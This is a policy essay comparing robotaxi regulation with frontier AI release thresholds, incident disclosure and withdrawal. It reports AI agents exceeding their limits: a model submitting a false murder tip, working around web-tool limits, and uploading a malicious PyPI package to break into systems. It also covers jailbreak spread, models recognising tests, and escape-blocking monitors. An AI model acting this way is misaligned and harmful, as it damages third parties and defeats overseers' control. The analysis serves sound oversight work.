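California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road in a day, and the American government made Anthropic withdraw two hosted models almost as abruptly. Withdrawing a hosted model is therefore quite like withdrawing a fleet, except that it doesn't take back an attack program that somebody has already copied from the model. The comparison fails when a developer publishes a model's weights, the files that let others run and modify it.

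The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, offered it through its own services immediately, and promised to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were public. Moonshot thus had about 12 days in which it could have decided to withhold the weights. But, like Musk with his three-week promise in Austin, it set a deadline without saying what result would make it hold back.

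Moonshot took the risk of misuse seriously. It found that its model had become better at hacking as a side effect of training, so it removed security-related material from two training stages. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to take control of the software within three attempts (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

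| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro before the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

These scores, from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), support Moonshot's best defence. Attackers could already use an open model that did better on the test, so K3.1 Pro arguably added little to what they could do. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It also argued that open models help defenders check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Closed models with vetted access serve only some of those defenders.

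Moonshot compares its models with whatever other developers have already released. Its flagship's score rose from 33.3% to 81.0% between one model and the next without breaking the principle, and the next developer can cite K3.1 Pro to justify its own release. Under the same rule, each robotaxi company could put a car on the road as long as a competitor's was more dangerous.

Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro is still less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months. But those models have safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, seldom writes exploits for ordinary users, so they may well get more practical help from a weaker open model. Users can also train an open model to stop refusing requests. Removing dangerous training data is therefore a sensible safeguard, though someone with enough resources could train the model on that data later.

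Few people own a machine that could run K3.1 Pro, because its 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, would occupy about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. But a criminal can rent such a machine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones and warned that they create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Waymo could call its cars back, but a developer can't call back published weights, so its judgment that release is safe has to hold for years, even against attack methods nobody has invented yet.

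### Harm before release

The model that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased, so a threshold that applies only to public release would not have covered it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, with different protections for each.

Robotaxis, like AI models, can cause harm before they are released to the public. Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg during a test, before the company had offered any driverless rides. A threshold at the start of driverless service would have come too late to prevent her death.

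The public can see robotaxi tests more easily than AI tests. Uber tested on public streets, where anybody could notice the cars and Arizona could have set conditions. An AI developer tests internally, which protects the public as long as containment holds, but outsiders may not know a dangerous model exists until containment fails.

### Where the match is close

Frequent updates cause the same difficulty in both fields. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers have traditionally concentrated on one deployment decision and given later updates less scrutiny, while AI developers revise their models much faster. Robotaxis already fall somewhere between these two cases. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1. There was evidence that Fable 5.1 behaved much the same whether or not it was told about a test, but if peralice's result holds up, that evidence no longer applied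 to Fable 5.2. Waymo repeats its review for each significant software update, and that practice makes just as much sense for a model.

Neither robotaxi developers nor AI developers can list every failure beforehand. Cummings's essay describes a Cruise car that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Its software estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and rejected correct laser measurements. No one had expected a car with that many sensors to hit a bus. OpenAI similarly says it finds it hard to match the safety cases of aviation and nuclear power because complexity emerges at each new level of AI capability.

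Correlated errors may be the closest match between robotaxis and frontier AI. Cummings describes a driver trapped among 20 Cruise cars that had all lost contact with the company's remote staff at the same time. A jailbreak that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, because they share the same weights. McDermid and colleagues extend the point to safeguards, since an AI system that supervises another may miss the same things if both learned from the same data, much as two identical sensors can miss the same pedestrian. But shared software also lets a company repair every car or every hosted copy with one update, provided the repair works.

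Competitive pressure is also similar in the two industries. Cummings warned that companies would cut corners to reach the market unless governments set clear standards. Uber halved the staff in its test cars so that it could run more of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both have release policies that take competitors' behaviour into account. A company can sincerely believe that the whole industry is moving too fast and still be reluctant to slow down alone. In September 2026, two weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI said it didn't think the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*).

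### How well does each feature match?

| Feature | Robotaxis | Frontier models | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Miles, supplemented by encounters of a given kind | Rates per attempt, but no common unit and no good forecast of attempts | Partial |
| Benchmark | Human crash rates | Human error rates for ordinary work, none for new kinds of attack | Poor for the gravest risks |
| Severity | Usually a few people per crash | Possibly thousands of people in one event | Poor |
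| Misuse | Mostly accidental hazards | People searching for weaknesses and sharing them | Poor |
| Testing | Hard to cover rare situations | The same problem, and the model may recognise the test | Partial |
| Reversibility, hosted model | The company can ground the fleet | The developer can cut off access | Close |
| Reversibility, published weights | The company can ground the fleet | Nobody can recall the copies | Poor |
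| Harm before release | Test cars on public roads | Models that escape containment, often out of public view | Partial |
| Updates | New software can make old evidence unreliable | The same, often with larger changes | Close |
| Unlisted failures | New situations on the road | New situations over a much wider range of uses | Close |
| Correlated errors | Cars share software | Copies share weights, and safeguards may share blind spots | Close |
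| Competitive pressure | Early launches win cities and riders | Early releases win customers | Close |

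## What should a release threshold for a frontier model contain?

The robotaxi cases suggest five rules for a release threshold. A developer should set targets before seeing results, require several kinds of evidence, and approve a model only for a stated scope and scale. It should also treat the removal of any safeguard as a release decision, and stop expanding after one serious event that nobody can explain. All five rules need some adjustment for frontier models, and the rule about scale needs the most.

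### Set targets before seeing results

Waymo's staff propose targets before they evaluate a release, but OpenAI already had a Critical model waiting when it wrote its standard for such models. A developer worried about a new kind of cyberattack has no equivalent of the human crash rate to start from, so it has to decide how much added risk is acceptable and work back from that to something it can test.

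Koessler and colleagues propose doing this with a risk model, which maps the steps between a model's abilities and the harm. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a cyberattack costing over $10 billion. It estimates that 20 groups a year will try to use the model for such an attack, that 1% of them will get past the safeguards, and that 1% of those will succeed because of the model's help. The added risk is 20 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 500, which is 20 times the limit. To meet the limit, the safeguards could let through only 0.05% of the groups. These inputs are invented, but they show how a company can use a limit on harm to set a target for its safeguards before anyone runs a test.

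Company policies often fail to link their thresholds to risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 10% for how well risk modelling supported its thresholds. The company promised enough protection to continue "in a safe manner" but didn't define that phrase precisely or explain why its safeguards would keep the remaining risk acceptable.

The company also has to say which risk it is limiting. A limit on one kind of harm should be stricter than a limit on all harms combined. For example, American rocket-launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, and now allow 100 in a million from all three combined. The baseline matters too. If every developer counts its rivals' expected models as background risk, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Moonshot's comparison with models already on the market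 has this weakness.

AI developers can't simply copy a risk limit from another industry, because those limits vary widely. According to Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They therefore want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them. A company whose estimate exceeded the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or bring in outside testers, before it could release the model. The limit would still affect the decision, because the launch team could no longer make it alone.

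A developer can't set a target for a danger it hasn't thought of. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. A release threshold therefore needs a default rule for dangerous abilities that have no target. If tests reveal one, the release should wait until people outside the launch team have set a target for it.

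### Require several kinds of evidence

Cruise's collision rate didn't measure what its cars did after a collision, and Waymo's twelve criteria serve partly to protect against such gaps. Frontier developers have even more reason to want varied evidence, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Ten sets of test questions provide little more evidence than one if the model recognises them all.

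Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe four arguments that a developer can make, each of which needs different evidence:

- Inability: the model can't cause serious harm even if it tries. The evidence is mostly poor results on hard tests of dangerous abilities.
- Control: safeguards would stop it. The evidence comes from determined attacks on those safeguards.
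- Trustworthiness: the model could cause harm but reliably won't. This may require evidence from its training and internal workings, since a model might behave well only when tested.
- Deference: other AI systems have checked the model. The developer then has to show that those systems are trustworthy.

Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability, the argument that a model isn't capable of causing the harm in question, and warned that this argument would fail as models improved. It has already failed for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, since the model broke into a hardened operating system. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting the other three types of argument.

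For any severe harm, a threshold should require at least two of these arguments, and a serious failure in any argument the developer relies on should block the release. For example, a developer that relied on control and trustworthiness couldn't use good behaviour in tests to excuse a safeguard that outside attackers had broken. This is stricter than Waymo's practice of weighing all the results together, but the worst outcome from a frontier model is also much worse than the worst from a robotaxi.

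### Approve a stated scope and scale

Waymo approves a particular car and software version for certain roads and a limited number of miles. A frontier developer can similarly approve a model for certain users, tools and kinds of work, with specified safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic already do much of this through different levels of access.

Good results at one release level don't carry over fully to the next. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example for autonomous vehicles in which an assessor starts 80% confident that a system is reliable enough. After 200 scenarios without a failure in a new setting, a cautious calculation raises this to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 90%, and further evidence from there would hardly help. The new setting in this example is easier than the old one, whereas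 a model that moves from vetted researchers to the general public enters a harder one.

The scope should also cover unintended uses that the developer ought to expect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### How much use do 3,000 clean tests support?

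Suppose testers make 3,000 varied attempts to get past a model's safeguards and none succeeds. The 3/n rule puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 3/3,000, or 0.1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons to remember this rule when they read about operations with no complications. If users then make 50,000 comparable requests, the safeguards could fail about 50 times.

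Fifty is a cautious upper limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can mislead when people use them in later decisions. An assessor who initially treated every failure rate as equally likely would expect about 17 failures, and another common neutral assumption gives about 8. Neither assumption is obviously right, so it is reasonable to base a safety cap on the upper limit as long as nobody mistakes it for a prediction.

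A cap on requests works like Waymo's cap on miles. If a developer will accept at most L expected failures and has n clean tests, it divides L by the upper limit on the failure rate:

L ÷ (3/n) = L × n/3

With 3,000 clean tests and a limit of five expected failures, the cap is 5,000 comparable requests. Lowering the limit to one reduces the cap to 1,000 requests. To allow all 50,000 requests at that lower limit, the developer would need 150,000 clean tests.

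It could also expand in stages and count each request that the safeguards handled correctly as further evidence:

| Stage | Failure-free attempts so far | Upper limit on the failure rate | Requests allowed in this stage, with at most five expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 5,000 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 0.038% | 13,300 |
| 3 | 21,300 | 0.014% | 35,500 |

After three clean stages, users would have made almost 54,000 such requests. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, developed a more careful version of this approach for autonomous vehicles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that their method ties each stage to a cautious estimate of the chance of operating without failure for a limited future period.

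Koopman rejected this kind of reasoning in a 2022 talk, *Test-centric safety assurance*. He called testing without a driver unsafe and said phased deployment wouldn't fix the problem. He is right that the public bears the risk while the company collects evidence. A cap limits that risk, but the company still needs a good argument for the first stage.

The cap applies only to requests of the kind the testers tried. If one conversation in 10,000 contained an attempt to get help with ransomware, a cap of 5,000 attempts would allow 50 million conversations. To count the attempts, the developer would have to recognise them, and those that get past the safeguards may be the hardest to recognise. Someone can check every answer during testing, but once the model is in service, a stage that appears free of failures may contain some that nobody noticed.

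For the most serious harms, a developer can't use the formula to justify a release. Suppose every safeguard failure led to catastrophe and the developer would accept only a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Then 3,000 tests without a safeguard failure would support only a tenth of a request. The developer would also have to show that a safeguard failure would rarely lead to catastrophe, for instance because the attacker would still lack equipment or skill.

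### Can a developer forecast failures it hasn't seen?

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learned more from tests that produced no dangerous answers by measuring near misses. They estimated p, the probability that a query would produce a dangerous answer, even when the model usually refused. They converted p into a score, −log(−log p), and found that the highest score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. By fitting a line to the ten riskiest test queries, they could forecast how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set.

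In tests on Claude models from 2024, researchers used between 100 and 1,000 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the highest probability of a dangerous answer to any one of 10,000 to 90,000 such queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They also found that many queries with small individual risks can add up to a high chance of at least one dangerous answer.

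A developer could use such a forecast to lower its cap before any safeguard failed. But the forecast requires the test queries to resemble real ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that the forecast may be wrong when real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lacked.

### Why attackers break the calculation

Both the cap and the forecast treat requests as random draws from a fixed pool. But attackers change their requests when they see what works, and Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who did not adapt in this way.

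Suppose one attempt in 10,000 gets past the safeguards. Testers making 3,000 attempts would have about a 74% chance of finding nothing, and the developer might then set a cap of 5,000 attempts, meant to allow five failures. Attackers making 5,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of finding a way through. If one of them found it on the 2,000th attempt and everybody copied it, the remaining 3,000 attempts would all succeed.

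Once a working attack spreads, the damage depends mainly on how quickly the developer responds. At 100 successful attempts an hour, an attack succeeds 2,400 times if the developer takes a day to block it and 100 times if the developer takes an hour. A release threshold should include a maximum time for detecting and fixing a serious vulnerability, and the developer should test whether its staff can meet it. The developer should also pay outside attackers to keep adapting their methods, and report how long they took to get past the safeguards. Caps and response times are meaningless for a model with published weights, so the developer has to assume that attackers will eventually remove the safeguards.

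### Treat the removal of a safeguard as a release

Uber removed its test cars' protections one at a time, and each decision looked defensible. A frontier developer could do the same in many ways, such as loosening a filter that annoys legitimate customers, cutting monitoring to save computing power or giving the model access to a new tool. If a filter stops 90% of the attacks that reach it, removing it lets ten times as many through.

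Developers adjust their safeguards far more often than Uber changed its cars, and fully reviewing every adjustment would delay improvements. A workable rule would require developers to redo the affected parts of their safety argument only when a change weakens protection or lets the model do more.

Buhl and colleagues suggest listing in advance which changes the existing approval covers and which require a new one. In their example, the approval covers a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools, and the developer must make its case again if the model improves by more than that. The developer should also compare its current safeguards with those in place at the last full approval. If it compares them only with last week's, many small reductions could add up without anyone reviewing the total.

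### Let one serious unexplained event halt expansion

Waymo kept its cars on freeways after the incidents of 5 and 6 November, and three more followed on the 9th. Counting failures alone can make it seem reasonable to continue. If one of 3,000 tests fails instead of none, the upper limit on the failure rate rises only from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and the cap in the earlier example falls from 5,000 requests to about 3,200.

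However, that calculation assumes the tests sampled the right kinds of failure. A failure nobody can explain gives reason to doubt this assumption, because the developer doesn't know what else might cause it.

A frontier developer should treat some warning signs as serious events even when nobody is hurt. Examples include a model that leaves its test environment, a jailbreak that works across many dangerous subjects, and evidence that a model hid an ability. With hundreds of millions of users, odd behaviour will turn up every day, so the developer has to define "serious" before the release. Otherwise, it will either halt constantly or always find a reason not to halt.

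Halting expansion is a limited response in which existing customers can keep their access while the developer adds no new users, tools or permissions. Before expansion resumes, staff should have to reproduce the failure and show that their correction works in new situations, because Waymo had believed its closed-lane problem was under control. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it should wait until it can explain the failure.

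### What would a safety case add?

These rules produce limits, test results and records, but somebody still has to explain why they justify the release. Buhl and colleagues propose that developers do this in a safety case, which sets out the scope, objective, arguments and evidence. Their sample objective is that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise. One team writes the case, another reviews it, and the company's leaders then decide whether to release the model, ideally with outside reviewers involved.

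A safety case for Astra would have required OpenAI to explain why its safeguards and test results meant the risk was below a stated level, and a reviewer could then have identified the weakest step in the argument. OpenAI would also have had to justify its thresholds, since a company can follow its own policy exactly and still release something dangerous.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that work on frontier safety cases has borrowed the name from safety engineering but left out much of the method. According to the paper, this work mostly tries to show that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong. Engineers in other industries start building the case with the first design decisions and continue until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices made throughout its development, and bird-strike tests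 are only one part of the argument. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document used to justify a decision the company has already made.

In one example, about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, developers can't remove every relevant document from the training data, so they train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, they also train the model to reason about safety rules before answering. A named risk owner then accepts the remaining risk, including the chance that the refusal training has made the model more likely to flatter its users.

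In a release decision, reviewers using this approach would ask what the company did before and during training, which alternatives it rejected and who accepted the remaining risk. Moonshot's removal of hacking material would count as evidence, but Moonshot would also have to explain why it didn't remove more.

The criticism is useful but somewhat overstated, because Buhl and colleagues do recommend starting the case during development and updating it after release, as Feakins and colleagues partly acknowledge. The comparison with engines is also limited. An engineer can calculate why a stronger fan blade should survive a bird, but nobody can predict nearly as well how removing a set of documents will affect a model. The case should include records from development, but tests of the finished model need more weight than they would for an engine.

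Feakins and colleagues also rely on a British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that a company must keep reducing it until further effort would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The principle doesn't help much by itself when a model has a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, although they suggest that it helps. The severity of such a catastrophe seems infinite, and no effort is out of proportion to preventing an infinite harm. Many industries also set an upper limit above which a risk is unacceptable however hard it is to reduce, and frontier developers would need such a limit too.

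### Objections

Critics of risk thresholds can fairly object that nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If a risk model has five steps and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 243 if all the errors point the same way, or about 12 if they are independent. Koessler and colleagues share this worry, but companies accept some risk with every release anyway. They suggest giving each step to a different assessor, which makes it harder to bias the total towards a convenient answer. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which connect the probabilities of separate steps and let analysts revise them as evidence arrives. These methods won't make a figure such as 1 in 10 million believable, but they can show which assumption matters most, and that is often enough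 to decide which safeguard to test next.

Competition is a harder problem, because a strong safety case for a very capable model might take years and few companies would pause alone for that long. Their staff could end up collecting reassuring evidence for a launch that nobody intends to stop. Buhl and colleagues say a developer shouldn't deploy a sufficiently dangerous model without an adequate safety case. That is sound advice, but it gives companies no new reason to follow it. They also suggest that regulators could start by requiring developers to submit their cases, before gaining the power to block a release. Officials could then at least see when a company had gone ahead on a weak argument. To stop a determined company, someone outside it would need the power to refuse permission, as California's DMV can for robotaxis.

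Delaying a release also delays its benefits. A hospital may wait longer for a useful research tool, and a security team may have to defend its network with a weaker model. Koessler and colleagues would consider these benefits when setting the acceptable level of risk, but not when deciding whether a particular model has exceeded it. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to relax the limit for every attractive product.

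Setting that level is harder for AI than for robotaxis. Kalra and Groves could compare deaths from waiting with deaths from launching early, but an AI regulator may have to weigh scientific discoveries against a small chance of a massacre. Maritime regulators derived an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit from aviation, measuring benefit by company revenue, but an AI company's revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery. A narrow first release reduces the harm from waiting, because vetted hospitals and security teams can use the model while the developer gathers evidence about wider use. The threshold should also include a date for each review, so that those still waiting for access get a decision and the reasons for it.

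## What should developers disclose after an incident, and when should they withdraw a model?

Even a good release threshold will let some failures through. The developer then has to decide what to tell the people affected, its regulators and the public, and whether to keep the model in service. Anthropic is the best-documented recent case because it published several incident reports between July and October 2026. A company that published nothing would leave outsiders with much less to criticise, so these reports don't show that Anthropic is the worst offender.

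### The false tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model completed and submitted the form, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Officers then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

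The police had gone 81 days without knowing. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", The Business Times reported, and reminded technology companies that such cases involve grieving families.

The tip did little harm, but only because the website treated it as spam. Anthropic should also have foreseen the problem, because a model that performs tasks on random live pages will eventually reach a form where a submission has real consequences.

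Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reported that Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits in its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged the real-world impact minimal. It described most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task, and said it was changing its training.

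Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) said the suspension would last until the company could guarantee control of its agents. This was a sensible precaution, although a model tested without the internet may behave differently once it has access.

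### The break-ins and a corrected explanation

Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that several models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the access until Anthropic told them.

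The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they try to retrieve a secret from a simulated network. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and said Claude had apparently believed its targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation on 9 September, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty environment.

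The July search covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set with internet access, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found that set in August while collecting material for METR. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic attributed both errors partly to its wish to disclose quickly, but a slower report would have left the affected organisations uninformed for longer. Its mistake was explaining the cause so confidently when the main evidence was what the model had written about its own beliefs.

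### What the August risk report left out

METR's other complaint concerned a risk report, not an incident. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

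In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR is right about the wording, because nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's later analysis of benchmark scores gave an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty that mattered most to a reader wondering whether the company had crossed a threshold.

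Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He acknowledged that the redactions in METR's assessment made it harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

### What must developers report by law?

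| Law | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an authority such as the police | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
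| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No; it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| The EU's AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |

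The EU's code of practice gives its signatories firmer deadlines for a first report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. They must update the report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. California also lets a developer amend its first report, so both systems allow for early reports being incomplete.

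The false tip falls well outside all three laws. The PyPI attack probably didn't require a report under SB 53 either, because nobody was injured and Anthropic found no attempt to evade its oversight. EU law might have required one if the damage was serious enough. An American robotaxi company must report even a collision that does only slight damage to another vehicle. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes and will miss many smaller failures that could be warning signs.

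A better rule would require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a real system, even if no one can show harm. Seven test runs in Anthropic's four incidents would have qualified, so the rule wouldn't overwhelm officials with reports. Developers could include less serious events, such as the false tip, in a monthly list.

### A procedure for disclosure

The cases suggest four rules.

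**An incident report should state the worst known fact in words.** Anthropic described one kind of behaviour as "submitting a sensitive form on a real website". Few readers would guess that this could mean offering the police information about a murder. The first sentence of a report should say what the model did and to whom. Cruise's staff failed to do this when they relied on a video. The report should also include a suspected fact if it would change how an official responds, and say that it is only suspected.

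A developer that needs to correct an earlier claim should publish the correction wherever it made the claim and send it to everyone who received the original. Anthropic did the hardest part well in September, when it said its July explanation was too strong and gave the evidence against it.

**Developers should preserve and share the full record of an incident.** That includes the prompts, the model's actions and written reasoning, the exact model version, the permissions it had and the state of each safeguard. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, which let outsiders examine Anthropic's interpretation. But developers can only share what they recorded. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters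 off*. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that disabled blocking also disabled logging, which must have made it much harder to find out whether anyone had asked for dangerous help.

Developers should name one person to approve every account of the incident and keep a list of who knows what. That person should also have the authority to restrict the model without waiting for a launch team. This is most important when more than one company is involved. Anthropic and its testing partner each needed to know whether the environment was connected to the internet, and a misunderstanding between them left it connected.

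A reasonable timetable would give the developer 24 hours after identifying an incident to warn anyone affected, and 72 hours to send regulators a first report. The Philadelphia delay shows why the developer also needs a target for how quickly it detects incidents, since a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't begin to run while an incident sits unnoticed in the logs for weeks.

### Secrets, security and unclear facts

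Trade secrecy is a better reason for Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment than it was for Tesla's redactions from its crash reports. If the worry is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing ways to speed it up would make the problem worse.

But that argument only justifies keeping methods secret, and Anthropic could have told the public that its speed-up might already be more than twofold without revealing how it achieved it. Secrecy is also a weak reason to withhold evidence from a regulator that can keep it confidential, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

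Security can justify delaying when a developer names a victim or describes a flaw. Anthropic withheld the names of organisations in its October report, partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses and partly at their request. The developer should still tell the victim at once, and set a date for publishing the details so that the omission doesn't become permanent. Security can also require faster disclosure. Anyone who had installed the PyPI package needed to know quickly that their passwords might have leaked.

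Reporting an incident before the facts are clear risks getting them wrong, as Anthropic's July account showed. Cruise's first press statement was also an honest mistake. A first report can reduce this risk by separating what happened from why. Developers can establish from logs within a day that the model uploaded a malicious package and that 15 systems installed it. It took weeks of experiments to examine whether the model knew the systems were real, and the answer is still uncertain.

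### When should a developer withdraw a model?

The developer should restrict whatever allowed the harm, and withdraw the whole model if it can't do that reliably. These are workable triggers:

| What the developer finds | Immediate restriction | Evidence needed to resume |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that gives serious help with a mass-casualty weapon | Block the subject for everyone outside vetted programmes; withdraw the model if the block fails | Outside attackers can't revive the jailbreak or find a close relative of it |
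| An agent that harms systems outside its task | Remove its internet access and its power to act; leave ordinary conversation available | The agent stays within bounds in new situations, and a separate control blocks it if it doesn't |
| A safeguard that was switched off | Close the affected route | The safeguard works on live traffic, and staff have reviewed past use |
| A model that evades monitoring or sabotages work | Stop internal use as well as public access | An explanation of the behaviour that outside investigators have tested |

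A developer should also withdraw a model when it can't tell which of these it faces and the worst possibility is grave. Officials may force a withdrawal, as the US government did with Anthropic's two models in June. If the developer has published the weights, it can only warn people and stop distributing copies.

The PyPI attack shows why a partial restriction can be enough. Mythos 5 was running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. Anthropic later tested those safeguards against the three main incidents and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. This is a good argument for keeping a protected model on sale, although Anthropic already understood the incidents when it ran the tests. The results do not show that the unprotected version is safe to run with even limited internet access.

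Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, describes a control that fits this second problem. A classifier watches for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or that unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. This control is useful because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

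The evidence that newer models behave well is less comforting. In a recreation of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. At a 30% rate, ten runs would have a 97% chance of producing at least one such action. Anthropic also found no single root cause. By the standard in the table, the newer models still need outside controls before they get unsupervised access to real systems for this kind of work.

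### Did the fix work in use?

A developer should keep an incident open after installing a fix, because the fix may not work. Waymo twice relied on fixes that proved inadequate when it restored or continued a service. With an AI model, a failed fix could also look successful if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

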